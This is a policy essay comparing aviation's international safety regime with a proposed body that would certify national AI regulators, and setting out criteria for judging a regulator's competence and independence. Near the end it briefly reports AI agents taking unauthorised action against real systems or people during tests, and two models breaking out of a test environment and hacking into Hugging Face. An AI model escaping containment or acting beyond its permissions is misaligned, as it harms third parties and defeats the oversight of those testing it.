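The numbers come from the Aviation Safety Network, the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database, but the total for 2019 varies with the source and the date of the count. The network first listed 20 fatal accidents for that year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020), and presumably added others later. Its count includes passenger and cargo flights by aircraft certified for as few as 14 passengers (Creedy, *2019 still one of aviation's safest years despite 737 MAX*, 2020). IATA counted only eight fatal accidents that year.

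The stated growth in passengers also looks too high. Airlines carried roughly 9 million people in 1945 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, a roughly 500-fold increase. Even so, comparing raw accident totals understates how much safer flying became. By these figures, accidents per passenger were almost 900 times lower in 2019 than in 1945, although larger aircraft account for part of the drop.

It is hard to tell how much credit ICAO's regime deserves for the decline. The Chicago Convention came into force only in 1947, the FAA began assessing foreign authorities in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits started in 1999. For most of those 75 years, aviation had common standards and mutual recognition but no systematic audits and no organised exclusion of badly supervised airlines. It also had jet engines, weather radar and flight simulators, which may explain some of the decline. The record shows that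 an industry can become very safe under national regulators who share common rules, but it doesn't show that audits and denial of access, the parts of the system that the AI proposal most depends on, made aviation safe.

### What treaties achieve in other fields

Trager and colleagues also cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that combines earlier measurements of what treaties achieved. According to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview about the study, the researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those studies covered 53 treaties.

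The earlier studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far an estimated effect lies from zero compared with its margin of error. This makes the results comparable, but a Z-statistic reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the effect. A small effect in a very large study can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one.

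The study covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL Publishes Groundbreaking Global Legal Epidemiological Research* (2022), a summary from the research group behind the study. Of the four features of treaty design the study compared (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* therefore suggests that enforcement could make environmental and other treaties more effective.

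This fits what happened in aviation, where audits alone moved many governments less than the loss of access moved Mexico.

But Trager and colleagues slightly overstate what the study found. They describe agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws as the most likely to succeed. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties about trade and finance did well, which doesn't show that trade restrictions make a safety treaty work. Governments may comply with trade agreements because they profit from the trade itself. Aviation was not one of the six fields, and treaties in the closest one, maritime matters, did badly even though ports can detain unsafe ships. That category may include subjects with little connection to ship safety, so this result isn't strong evidence against the aviation model either.

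### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if it calculated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. On each flight, one faulty sensor sent MCAS false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

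The FAA had certified the MAX, and other authorities had accepted its work with limited checks of their own. American law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to a manufacturer's employees, and the agency had delegated much of the assessment of the MAX, including its MCAS software, to Boeing. Governments around the world were therefore, in effect, relying on Boeing to judge its own aircraft. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that everyone at the FAA understood the change. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

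China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Indonesia did so the same day. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy, but Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU stopped MAX flights on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

None of these governments waited for ICAO to rule that American certification fell below the minimum standard. An ICAO audit would probably have given them no warning, because the United States scores well above the world average and auditors check whether an authority has suitable procedures and staff, not whether it has understood a particular piece of software.

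When the FAA cleared the modified MAX to fly in November 2020, most other authorities still did not rely on its judgment alone. The EU's aviation safety agency reviewed the design itself and did not clear the aircraft until January 2021, with some conditions that the FAA had not imposed. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

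A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and requires the FAA to approve each company employee who does delegated work. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind critical new features before it delegates their assessment. It still delegates work because it doesn't have enough engineers to do everything. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began to return part of that job to Boeing.

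In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The factory had not refitted the bolts meant to hold it in place. This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, before other governments had to decide whether to act without it.

The MAX case shows that denying market access can work even against the country with the most influence over aviation, because Boeing sells a large share of its aircraft abroad and needs foreign approval. But governments acted only after 346 people had died. Few could have acted sooner, because most aviation authorities employ nobody who can review flight-control software and so must either trust the FAA or follow another authority that has decided not to.

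### Russia and the leased aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered companies to end their aircraft leases to Russian airlines by 28 March. More than 500 foreign-owned aircraft were in Russia at the time, many registered in Bermuda or Ireland. The Bermudian and Irish authorities were responsible for the airworthiness of the aircraft on their registers but could no longer check them. On 12 March Bermuda suspended the certificates of those on its register, saying it couldn't confidently call them airworthy. Two days later Russia adopted a law that let its airlines put foreign aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them.

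Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. When aircraft flown by Russian airlines were on two registers, it was unclear which authority was responsible for their airworthiness. By then, Western sanctions had cut the airlines off from official spare parts and technical support from Airbus and Boeing.

After its information request, ICAO issued a Significant Safety Concern. The 2022 Assembly condemned the double registration and denied Russia a Council seat. The Russian airlines kept the aircraft, and the concern was still open at the end of 2024.

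Denial of access has done no better. The EU has banned airlines certified in Russia since April 2022, according to Airways' *The EU Air Safety List*. The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) counted 22 of them, and the number was the same in June 2026. Like the American downgrade, the ban took no access away from Russian airlines, because the EU had already closed its airspace to them over the war. Thailand and Mexico could expect to recover their access if they fixed their aviation authorities, but better oversight would not get Russian airlines back into Europe while the war continued.

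Russia also has a very large domestic market, and countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates continued to admit its airlines. But Russian media reported in 2022 that China was refusing entry to re-registered Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Russian airlines also avoided sending these aircraft to places where the owners might seize them. Some owners later accepted money from the Russian side and gave up their claims, which settled who owned those aircraft but left open whether anybody was supervising them properly.

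### Jamming, and what powerful states can ignore

Aircraft find their position partly from satellite signals, which a transmitter on the ground can drown out (jamming) or imitate (spoofing). Pilots have other ways to navigate, but interference adds to their work and can set off false warnings or disable real ones. At ICAO's 2025 Assembly, member states condemned Russia and North Korea, in separate resolutions, for repeated interference from their territory. According to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* (2025), the Assembly endorsed the Council's finding that both countries had infringed the Chicago Convention, and deplored that the interference had continued despite the Council's earlier concerns.

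The resolutions urgently called on both governments to comply but imposed no penalty. Barring the two countries' airlines would be an odd remedy anyway, because the airlines aren't doing the jamming. North Korea's Air Koryo flies to only a handful of foreign cities, so it has little access to lose. The people at risk are mostly on other countries' aircraft, sometimes in other countries' airspace, and those countries' governments can do little beyond warning pilots and keeping older navigation aids in service.

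Trager and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where they think the great powers' shared interests make governance easier. This is still broadly true of safety standards. American and Chinese officials both want safe aircraft, and both countries admit ICAO's auditors. But Russia no longer shares these interests where the rules interfere with the war. Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, has openly broken the convention for more than four years and remains a member of ICAO.

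The United States was more vulnerable than Russia because its largest aircraft manufacturer had more to lose. A government that has already given up foreign markets, or values something else more than access to them, can ignore the regime indefinitely.

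## The proposal for an international body that certifies national AI oversight

In aviation, each government decides for itself whether to ban airlines from a country with poor safety oversight. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed making that decision nearly automatic for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would check how well each state supervises its AI industry and certify those that meet an agreed minimum. Certified states would refuse AI from uncertified ones. The IAIO does not exist, and the proposal left much of the body's procedure open. Most of the twelve co-authors were academics and policy researchers, and two were from Microsoft.

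### What a certificate would mean

The IAIO would certify states rather than companies or models, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. A state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that its regulator can reliably enforce them. Enforcement is harder to assess than legislation. Trager and colleagues suggest following the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

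The standards would be a minimum, and each state could choose its own legal methods for meeting them. Trager and colleagues expect states to agree most easily on threats to public safety and to keep disagreeing on matters such as privacy.

Each member would enforce certification through national laws that ban the import or sale of AI products unless every jurisdiction in their supply chain is certified. The ban would also cover other goods whose supply chains use uncertified AI, so it might apply to a car part designed with the help of an uncertified model. An equivalent rule in aviation would have India bar both a badly supervised airline and any shoes made from leather the airline had carried. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law permits the proposed bans.

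Members could also withhold specialised chips and AI models from uncertified states. Existing export-control groups, such as those for missile and chemical technology, share information about sensitive sales and try to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing seller. An AI group could do the same. Exporting governments could still refuse to sell chips to a certified state for other reasons.

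### Three licences and an outdated threshold

As an example of what the IAIO might require, Trager and colleagues sketch a national law with three kinds of licence:

1. Models: a developer would need a licence to train or release a model that takes more than, say, 10²⁴ operations to train. It would describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator could check that training took place on the declared hardware and set conditions on access to the finished model.
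2. Companies: a firm that trains models with more than a set amount of computing would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
3. Data centres: an operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip it bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁴ is a million billion billion of them. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

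training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. With that many tokens, a model reaches the threshold at 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²), or about 11 billion parameters. A model of that size can run on a good laptop.

The threshold for data centres is roughly consistent with the one for models. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A thousand of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

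The largest models had passed 10²⁴ training operations before Trager and colleagues suggested that threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the threshold. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 500 times the threshold. Developers seldom publish these figures, but the leading models of 2026 have probably used even more. Lawmakers have also chosen higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

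Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting, partly because algorithms become more efficient. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would take about 3 × 10²² three years later.

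If the IAIO raised its compute threshold as the largest models grew, it would stop covering models as capable as those that worried people in 2023. If it lowered the threshold as training became more efficient, national regulators would have to license a great many small developers. No single threshold can track both model size and efficiency, so the IAIO would probably also need tests of what models can do.

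### A country gains and loses its certificate

Tarvia is an invented country of 20 million people. It has one company that trains models above the threshold and four data centres with more than 1,000 chips. Nobody regulates the company or the data centres. The company sells mainly to banks in IAIO member states, which are about to bar uncertified AI, so it asks its own government to regulate it. Trager and colleagues don't describe warnings, deadlines or appeals, so those parts of the example are based on ICAO.

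Tarvia's parliament creates an authority that can inspect AI companies, fine them and revoke their licences. Parliament also bans imports of uncertified AI and restricts chip exports, because the IAIO requires both. Tarvia then applies for certification.

The IAIO's assessors find nothing wrong with the law. When they ask how the authority reviewed the company's latest model, they learn that none of its eight employees can test a model and that the staff copied their conclusions from the company's report. The assessors refuse the certificate. They offer to lend Tarvia experts or to inspect the company for it, and the government chooses the inspections.

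A year later Tarvia gets its certificate. The company can sell to the banks, and exporters in other member states may supply chips to its data centres if their governments have no other objection. Tarvia must also apply the same restrictions to others, so its call centres stop using cheap software from an uncertified neighbour.

Two years later, the company trains a much larger model without a licence. It splits the work between two data centres so that neither appears to be training a large model. Trager and colleagues anticipate this, which is one reason they want data centre operators to report their customers' activity. One operator does report it, but the company is among the country's largest employers, and a minister tells the authority to drop the case.

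The IAIO gives Tarvia's government 90 days to reopen the case and suspends the country's certificate when the government does nothing. The suspension is for the state's refusal to act on the company's offence, and the offence alone would not have led to it, since every country has companies that break the law.

Other members' import bans then apply without a further vote. The banks must stop using the company's models, and chip deliveries to Tarvia end. The bans also hurt a software firm in a certified country that built its main product on a Tarvian model, and a Tarvian manufacturer that used one to design brakes. Both will complain to their own governments, and such complaints are part of how the system is supposed to work. Tarvia gets its certificate back after the authority fines the company and the IAIO finds that ministers can no longer interfere.

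### Making refusal the default

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues suggest that, to be certified themselves, countries should have to ban imports from and exports to a violator after some notice. A member that wanted to spare the violator would then have to break the rules itself or persuade the others to change them. The International Maritime Organization, ICAO's counterpart for shipping, already oversees some rules that states must enforce through their own laws, and Trager and colleagues think this has worked well.

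Such an agreement would be harder to launch than one that merely asked members to adopt the bans, and it could unravel faster. If a large member left, it would lose its certification, and the remaining members would have to stop buying its AI. Some would leave rather than do so, and each departure would make the certificate less valuable to the rest. Trager and colleagues fear that losing a few key markets could start such a chain of departures. They expect that the agreement would then, at best, shrink to the weaker version, in which states are asked but not required to adopt the bans.

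A key supplier might do even more damage by leaving. Suppose a member's businesses get 80 per cent of their AI from American companies and sell hardly any AI abroad. If the United States left, the member would lose most of its AI by staying in but only a few exports by leaving. ICAO avoids this danger because a failed audit alone does not oblige anyone to ban that state's airlines.

### Who would inspect the companies

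Small states can struggle to pay for a few aircraft inspectors, and people who can test frontier models are scarcer. Trager and colleagues therefore want the IAIO to inspect companies when their home state asks it to. The state would still have to impose any penalties, but it would save the cost of building an agency and protecting its data from hackers, and might also find it cheaper to get certified.

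Certifying a state might be cheaper if the state relied on the IAIO's own inspectors to monitor companies. Trager and colleagues keep certification and company monitoring in separate branches, but an assessor who failed a state for poor inspections would still be criticising other IAIO staff. ICAO mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't inspect airlines.

Under the proposal, countries with leading AI companies would be expected to inspect those companies themselves. A serious safety test can require access to a developer's algorithms, data techniques and training settings, which an international inspector might pass on to a rival country, deliberately or not. The home regulator would see this information and share only what the IAIO needed to assess the state.

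Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company. He said people would have less faith in a lift if they read that the owner of the house had inspected it. Trager and colleagues use the remark to support the IAIO's inspection service, but it applies more strongly to the leading companies, whose own governments would be inspecting them while counting on their success. The IAIO's inspectors might also spend years examining second-tier developers without inspecting the companies that build the most dangerous models.

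Keeping secrets within each country also makes standards harder to write. To set a sensible computing threshold, for example, the IAIO needs to know how efficient the best algorithms are. It could estimate this without seeing the algorithms, from how much computing a model used and how it scored on standard tests. For more sensitive matters, Trager and colleagues look to how the IAEA handles intelligence. After secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services. It limits access to this material to a few employees, makes them sign confidentiality agreements, and lets governments brief its director general in private.

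A state could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it. Other governments would then have to trust its judgment, as they trusted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. Trager and colleagues expect their safeguards to reduce these difficulties but not eliminate them.

### Seats, legal form and first members

Governments with the strongest AI industries are unlikely to join a body in which others can easily outvote them. Trager and colleagues favor the IAEA's approach, which reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, as judged by the outgoing board. A similar rule for AI would give reserved seats to new countries as their industries caught up. At ICAO, even states of chief importance to aviation must win election to the Council, and Russia lost its seat in 2022. Reserved seats would prevent such losses, but they would also protect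 a leading AI state that ignored the rules. Trager and colleagues also want seats for technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers.

It is less clear whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, as ICAO does. Trager and colleagues worry that the great powers' rivalry over AI would carry over into a UN agency. The IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the Internet's domain name system, or a partnership between governments and private organisations, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Trager and colleagues leave the question open in their discussion, but in their summary of the regime they describe the IAIO as an independent non-profit. A non-profit could start work without a treaty, since its certificates would take effect through national law. Still, many governments would resent losing trade because of a private organisation's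 decision, especially if they had no vote in it.

A small group of like-minded countries could found the body. They would agree faster and share secrets more readily, and other countries might negotiate to avoid being left out. But countries that had no say in the standards would have less reason to respect them. Trager and colleagues want broader talks at the same time, and think a small group could keep stricter rules for its members even after a global body exists.

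Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit would start the process and that states would agree on the structure within six months. The Chicago Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since 52 governments negotiated it in little more than a month in 1944, though the Soviet Union stayed away and did not join ICAO until 1970. The first global AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, soon after the proposal came out, and produced a declaration but no new regulator.

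### How the IAIO differs from ICAO

ICAO publishes audit results but doesn't certify states, although Trager and colleagues refer at one point to ICAO "certification". No state has to exclude another's airlines because of a bad audit result.

| | ICAO | IAIO as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an assessment | Scores, with warnings about serious dangers | A certificate, which the state gets or doesn't |
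| Response of other states | Each decides for itself | Members refuse uncertified AI |
| What they refuse | Airlines and aircraft | AI products and goods that embody them |
| Exceptions | A state may notify a difference from a Standard | Full compliance, by methods of the state's choice |
| Inspection of companies | None | On request |
| Supplies for the industry | No restrictions | Members may withhold chips and models |
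| Duty to accept approved products | Yes, for airworthiness certificates and crew licences | None proposed |

The certificate has more in common with FATF's practice of listing countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. ICAO's scores have risen much less, but Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

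Standards for a pass-or-fail certificate are very hard to write. Under the proposal, states must reach and maintain full compliance. States average below 70 per cent in ICAO's audits, so the same rule in aviation would ground most of the world's international airlines. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would need either a short list of requirements or assessors who overlook small failings.

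The last row of the table may matter most to a country deciding whether to apply. A state that meets ICAO's minimum standards has a right to have its certificates and licences accepted abroad, but Trager and colleagues don't propose a similar right for AI. Even if Tarvia satisfied every assessor, other countries could still bar its models over privacy or national security. A duty to accept certified models would make the certificate more valuable, but few governments would agree to admit a powerful foreign model that their own experts had not tested.

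### Other designs

Ho and colleagues, who include three of the people who proposed the IAIO, had described a looser body a month earlier. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help states apply them, and might also monitor compliance. They compare it to ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. They also describe three other institutions, for building expert consensus, spreading access to AI and researching safety. The two main difficulties they name for the governance body are keeping standards up to date and giving countries a reason to take part. Trager and colleagues propose using market access to give countries that reason.

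Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries keep regulating AI themselves, while an agency modelled on the IAEA harmonises and monitors their regulation. A separate agreement would control advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls nuclear technology. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration is a good argument for relying more on chip controls than on bans on finished AI products, which any country with an Internet connection may be able to get round.

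But chip controls require some countries to let others decide what they may buy. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. Chinese institutions wrote most of it, though one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-authored the IAIO proposal. China would presumably object to an IAIO that withheld chips, whatever it thought of the standards.

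Some recent proposals would have outsiders oversee AI development directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review that recommends a treaty, would let a network of AI safety institutes pause work on dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, outlined in its *Summary* (2026), goes further. It would require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training runs above a certain size and ban runs above a higher limit. Developers would report their code and data to an international body, whose staff could inspect the data under supervision. This would give foreign inspectors access to company secrets that the proposal by Trager and colleagues keeps from them. If governments agreed to it, other countries would have much better evidence.

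An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, considers what China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could learn from bodies like ICAO. It attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to states' duty to notify ICAO when their rules differ from them, rather than to sanctions, but objects that such bodies can recommend but not compel. It proposes that the new organisation have standing committees of AI safety specialists whose conclusions would influence enforcement. The history of aviation supports the article's objection more than its praise for the notification duty. Many states don't reliably report their differences, and some governments that didn't act on ICAO's findings did act when they were threatened with losing flights.

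Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of studies of international institutions, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of looking for a single best analogy. Under this approach, ICAO is a model for setting standards, and other organisations are models for the other functions. This is sensible, but the functions still have to work together, as ICAO's standards do with the threat of losing foreign routes.

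All the stricter designs depend on whether someone can check what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, the main obstacle to these designs is political.

### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have adopted jurisdictional certification for AI. The September 2026 call led by Finland and Norway comes closest. Besides setting standards and enabling verification, the new institution it envisions might convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds, according to Komaitis. But the signatories have agreed only to explore the idea, and a meeting about a dangerous model would fall far short of a ban on it.

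On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The independent checks could one day extend to regulators, but the announcement does not propose certifying states or excluding those that fail.

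China's new organisation and the UN Secretary-General's plan for a multilateral framework are also about cooperation or oversight in general. Neither makes access to foreign markets depend on the quality of a country's AI regulator.

The United States poses a more basic problem, because Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will have national regulators for the IAIO to assess. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the government would settle on something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The White House and some of the leading companies then released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) in many ways welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation.

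The IAIO would look for standards in law and a regulator able to enforce them, so a voluntary commitment would not be enough. If the IAIO were operating today and applied its rules strictly, the United States would probably fail certification, and the founding members would have to begin by banning the American models that many of their own companies use.

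## How to judge whether a national AI regulator is competent and independent

The IAIO would have to decide what a good AI regulator looks like before it could certify a country. ICAO's eight critical elements are a useful start, because an AI regulator needs most of what an aviation authority needs, such as legal powers, trained staff and a record of fixing problems. The elements cover independence less thoroughly. Independence matters more for AI, since a government may see its leading AI company as a national asset and not want its regulator to slow the company down.

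### The eight elements in AI terms

Officials asked whether they supervise AI companies properly will usually answer yes. An assessor needs questions with answers in laws, files and demonstrations:

1. Legislation: Does the law let the regulator examine an unreleased model, its training records and the company's premises, and stop the release? The assessor would also ask for a case in which a company had to comply.
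2. Regulations: Do binding rules specify which models need testing, for which dangers, and what result would block a release? A rule that asks only for "appropriate" testing would fail.
3. Organisation and money: Is it clear who makes each decision, and can the regulator pay for as many people as its own workload estimate requires?
4. Qualified staff: Can the regulator's employees test a model for dangerous capabilities without the developer's help? The assessor would watch them do it.
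5. Tools and information: Do the staff have secure access to the model, including a version without its safeguards, and enough computing power to test it? The assessor would look at access logs and an outside security review.
6. Licensing: For the last three models released, did the regulator finish its review before the release, and did it require any changes?
7. Surveillance: Does the regulator test models again after important updates, and how did it learn of the last serious incident?
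8. Resolution of safety issues: What happened to the last ten serious problems the regulator found? The files should give the date of each order, the date the company complied and any fine it paid.

The fifth element includes containing the model during a test. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on 19 occasions across ten test runs.

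The seventh element in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* also requires an authority to supervise the people it designates to inspect on its behalf. An AI regulator that relies on outside testers, or on the developer's own employees as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, would have to check their work.

A new regulator may have no enforcement record only because no company has yet broken a rule. In that case, the assessor could run an exercise in which the regulator receives an invented test result suggesting that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If nobody knows who may stop the release, or the decision takes six weeks, the assessor has found a weakness that they would not have found by reading the law.

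### What independence means and how to test it

A regulator is independent if it can decide a case on the evidence even when the decision would hurt a minister, a company or the country's AI industry. Independence is separate from competence, so an agency protected from outside pressure may still know nothing about AI, and excellent testers may work for a minister who can suppress their report.

ICAO requires states to give inspectors guidance on ethics and conflicts of interest. Its eight elements contain no rule about who may dismiss the head of an aviation authority or overrule its decisions, so anyone assessing an AI regulator's independence would need extra tests.

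| Test | What the assessor would check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Who chooses the head, for how long, and the permitted grounds for dismissal | A minister can dismiss the head at will |
| Budget | Who sets it and how many years it covers | The government cuts it after an unpopular decision |
| Pay | Salaries compared with offers from AI companies, and how long posts stay empty | The regulator can't fill its senior testing posts |
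| Movement of staff | Where former employees went and which cases they had handled | An official reviews a model while seeking a job with its developer |
| Ministerial override | Whether ministers can reverse a decision and must publish their reasons | Ministers intervene privately and leave no record |
| National champions | Whether the regulator also promotes the industry, and how it treats domestic and foreign companies with similar faults | Only foreign companies receive orders |

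Some of these tests conflict. Britain's institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. A five-year ban on former employees working for AI companies would prevent some conflicts of interest but would probably deter many of the regulator's best applicants. A ban of six months to a year, with a rule that nobody reviews a company they hope to join, seems a better compromise.

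Ministers are sometimes justified in overriding the regulator. An elected government may have a good reason to allow a risky model, for example in a war, and voters can hold ministers responsible in a way they can't hold a regulator. But foreign governments need to know about the override, so the minister should have to give the order in writing and publish it.

Favouritism towards national champions is the hardest kind of bias to detect, because a regulator can satisfy every rule on appointments and budgets and still share the government's wish for a company to succeed. Comparing how it treats domestic and foreign companies helps only if there are enough cases. In a country with a single frontier developer, it might be better to compare the regulator's judgement of a model with the judgements of regulators elsewhere.

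### Two regulators with the same score

Orsia and Velmark are invented countries. An assessor asks each country's regulator 100 questions and, using ICAO's formula, gives both 70 per cent.

| Element | Questions | Orsia | Velmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 2. Regulations | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| 3. Organisation and money | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 4. Qualified staff | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5. Tools and information | 10 | 8 | 9 |
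| 6. Licensing | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 7. Surveillance | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Orsia's law is vague and gives the regulator no clear right to inspect a model. But the government and the banks can't buy any AI without the regulator's approval, so companies let its staff in and generally fix the problems the staff find. Velmark has an excellent law, but its regulator reads the documents that companies submit before a release, seldom looks at the model again, and has never enforced an order.

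Orsia scores 36 out of 60 (60 per cent) on the first five elements, which describe what a state has set up, and Velmark scores 55 (92 per cent). On the last three, which describe what the regulator does, Orsia scores 34 out of 40 (85 per cent) and Velmark scores 15 (38 per cent).

For now, other countries have more reason to trust Orsia than Velmark. Orsia's weakness would show if a company that sells nothing to the government or the banks refused an inspection and went to court. Its parliament could fix most of that weakness with one law. Velmark needs people who are willing and able to confront companies, and aviation authorities have improved most slowly in this area.

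Both regulators would fail under the FAA's rule that a country must satisfy all eight elements, and the result would not show which was safer to rely on. The IAIO could set a minimum for each element and publish separate results for laws and enforcement.

### The main regulators at the end of 2026

No existing regulator clearly meets all these criteria. The table gives the powers and resources of the four most important bodies.

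| Body | Power over frontier models | Published staff and money | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines | More than 125 staff in 2025, with 36 to 38 people enforcing the frontier rules in 2026 | Part of the European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; companies submit models voluntarily | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Part of the science and technology ministry |
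| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None of its own; tests by agreement | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can refuse registration and suspend public services | No separate figures for AI | Shares an office with a Communist Party commission |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers outside China, but they are very new. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine developers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, whereas *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*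 classes the office's powers as supervision of models already on the market. Either way, a developer doesn't need the office's approval to release a model.

The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which may be the same team counted differently. The Czech industry site AI Founders, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), reported that eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030. It expects the office to act mainly on complaints until it grows.

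The office has at least started using its new powers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But by early December it did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers, so an assessor could give it little credit yet for the eighth element.

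Its surveillance also looks weak. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The office got its enforcement powers shortly afterwards, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated such incidents in October as the first test of those powers.

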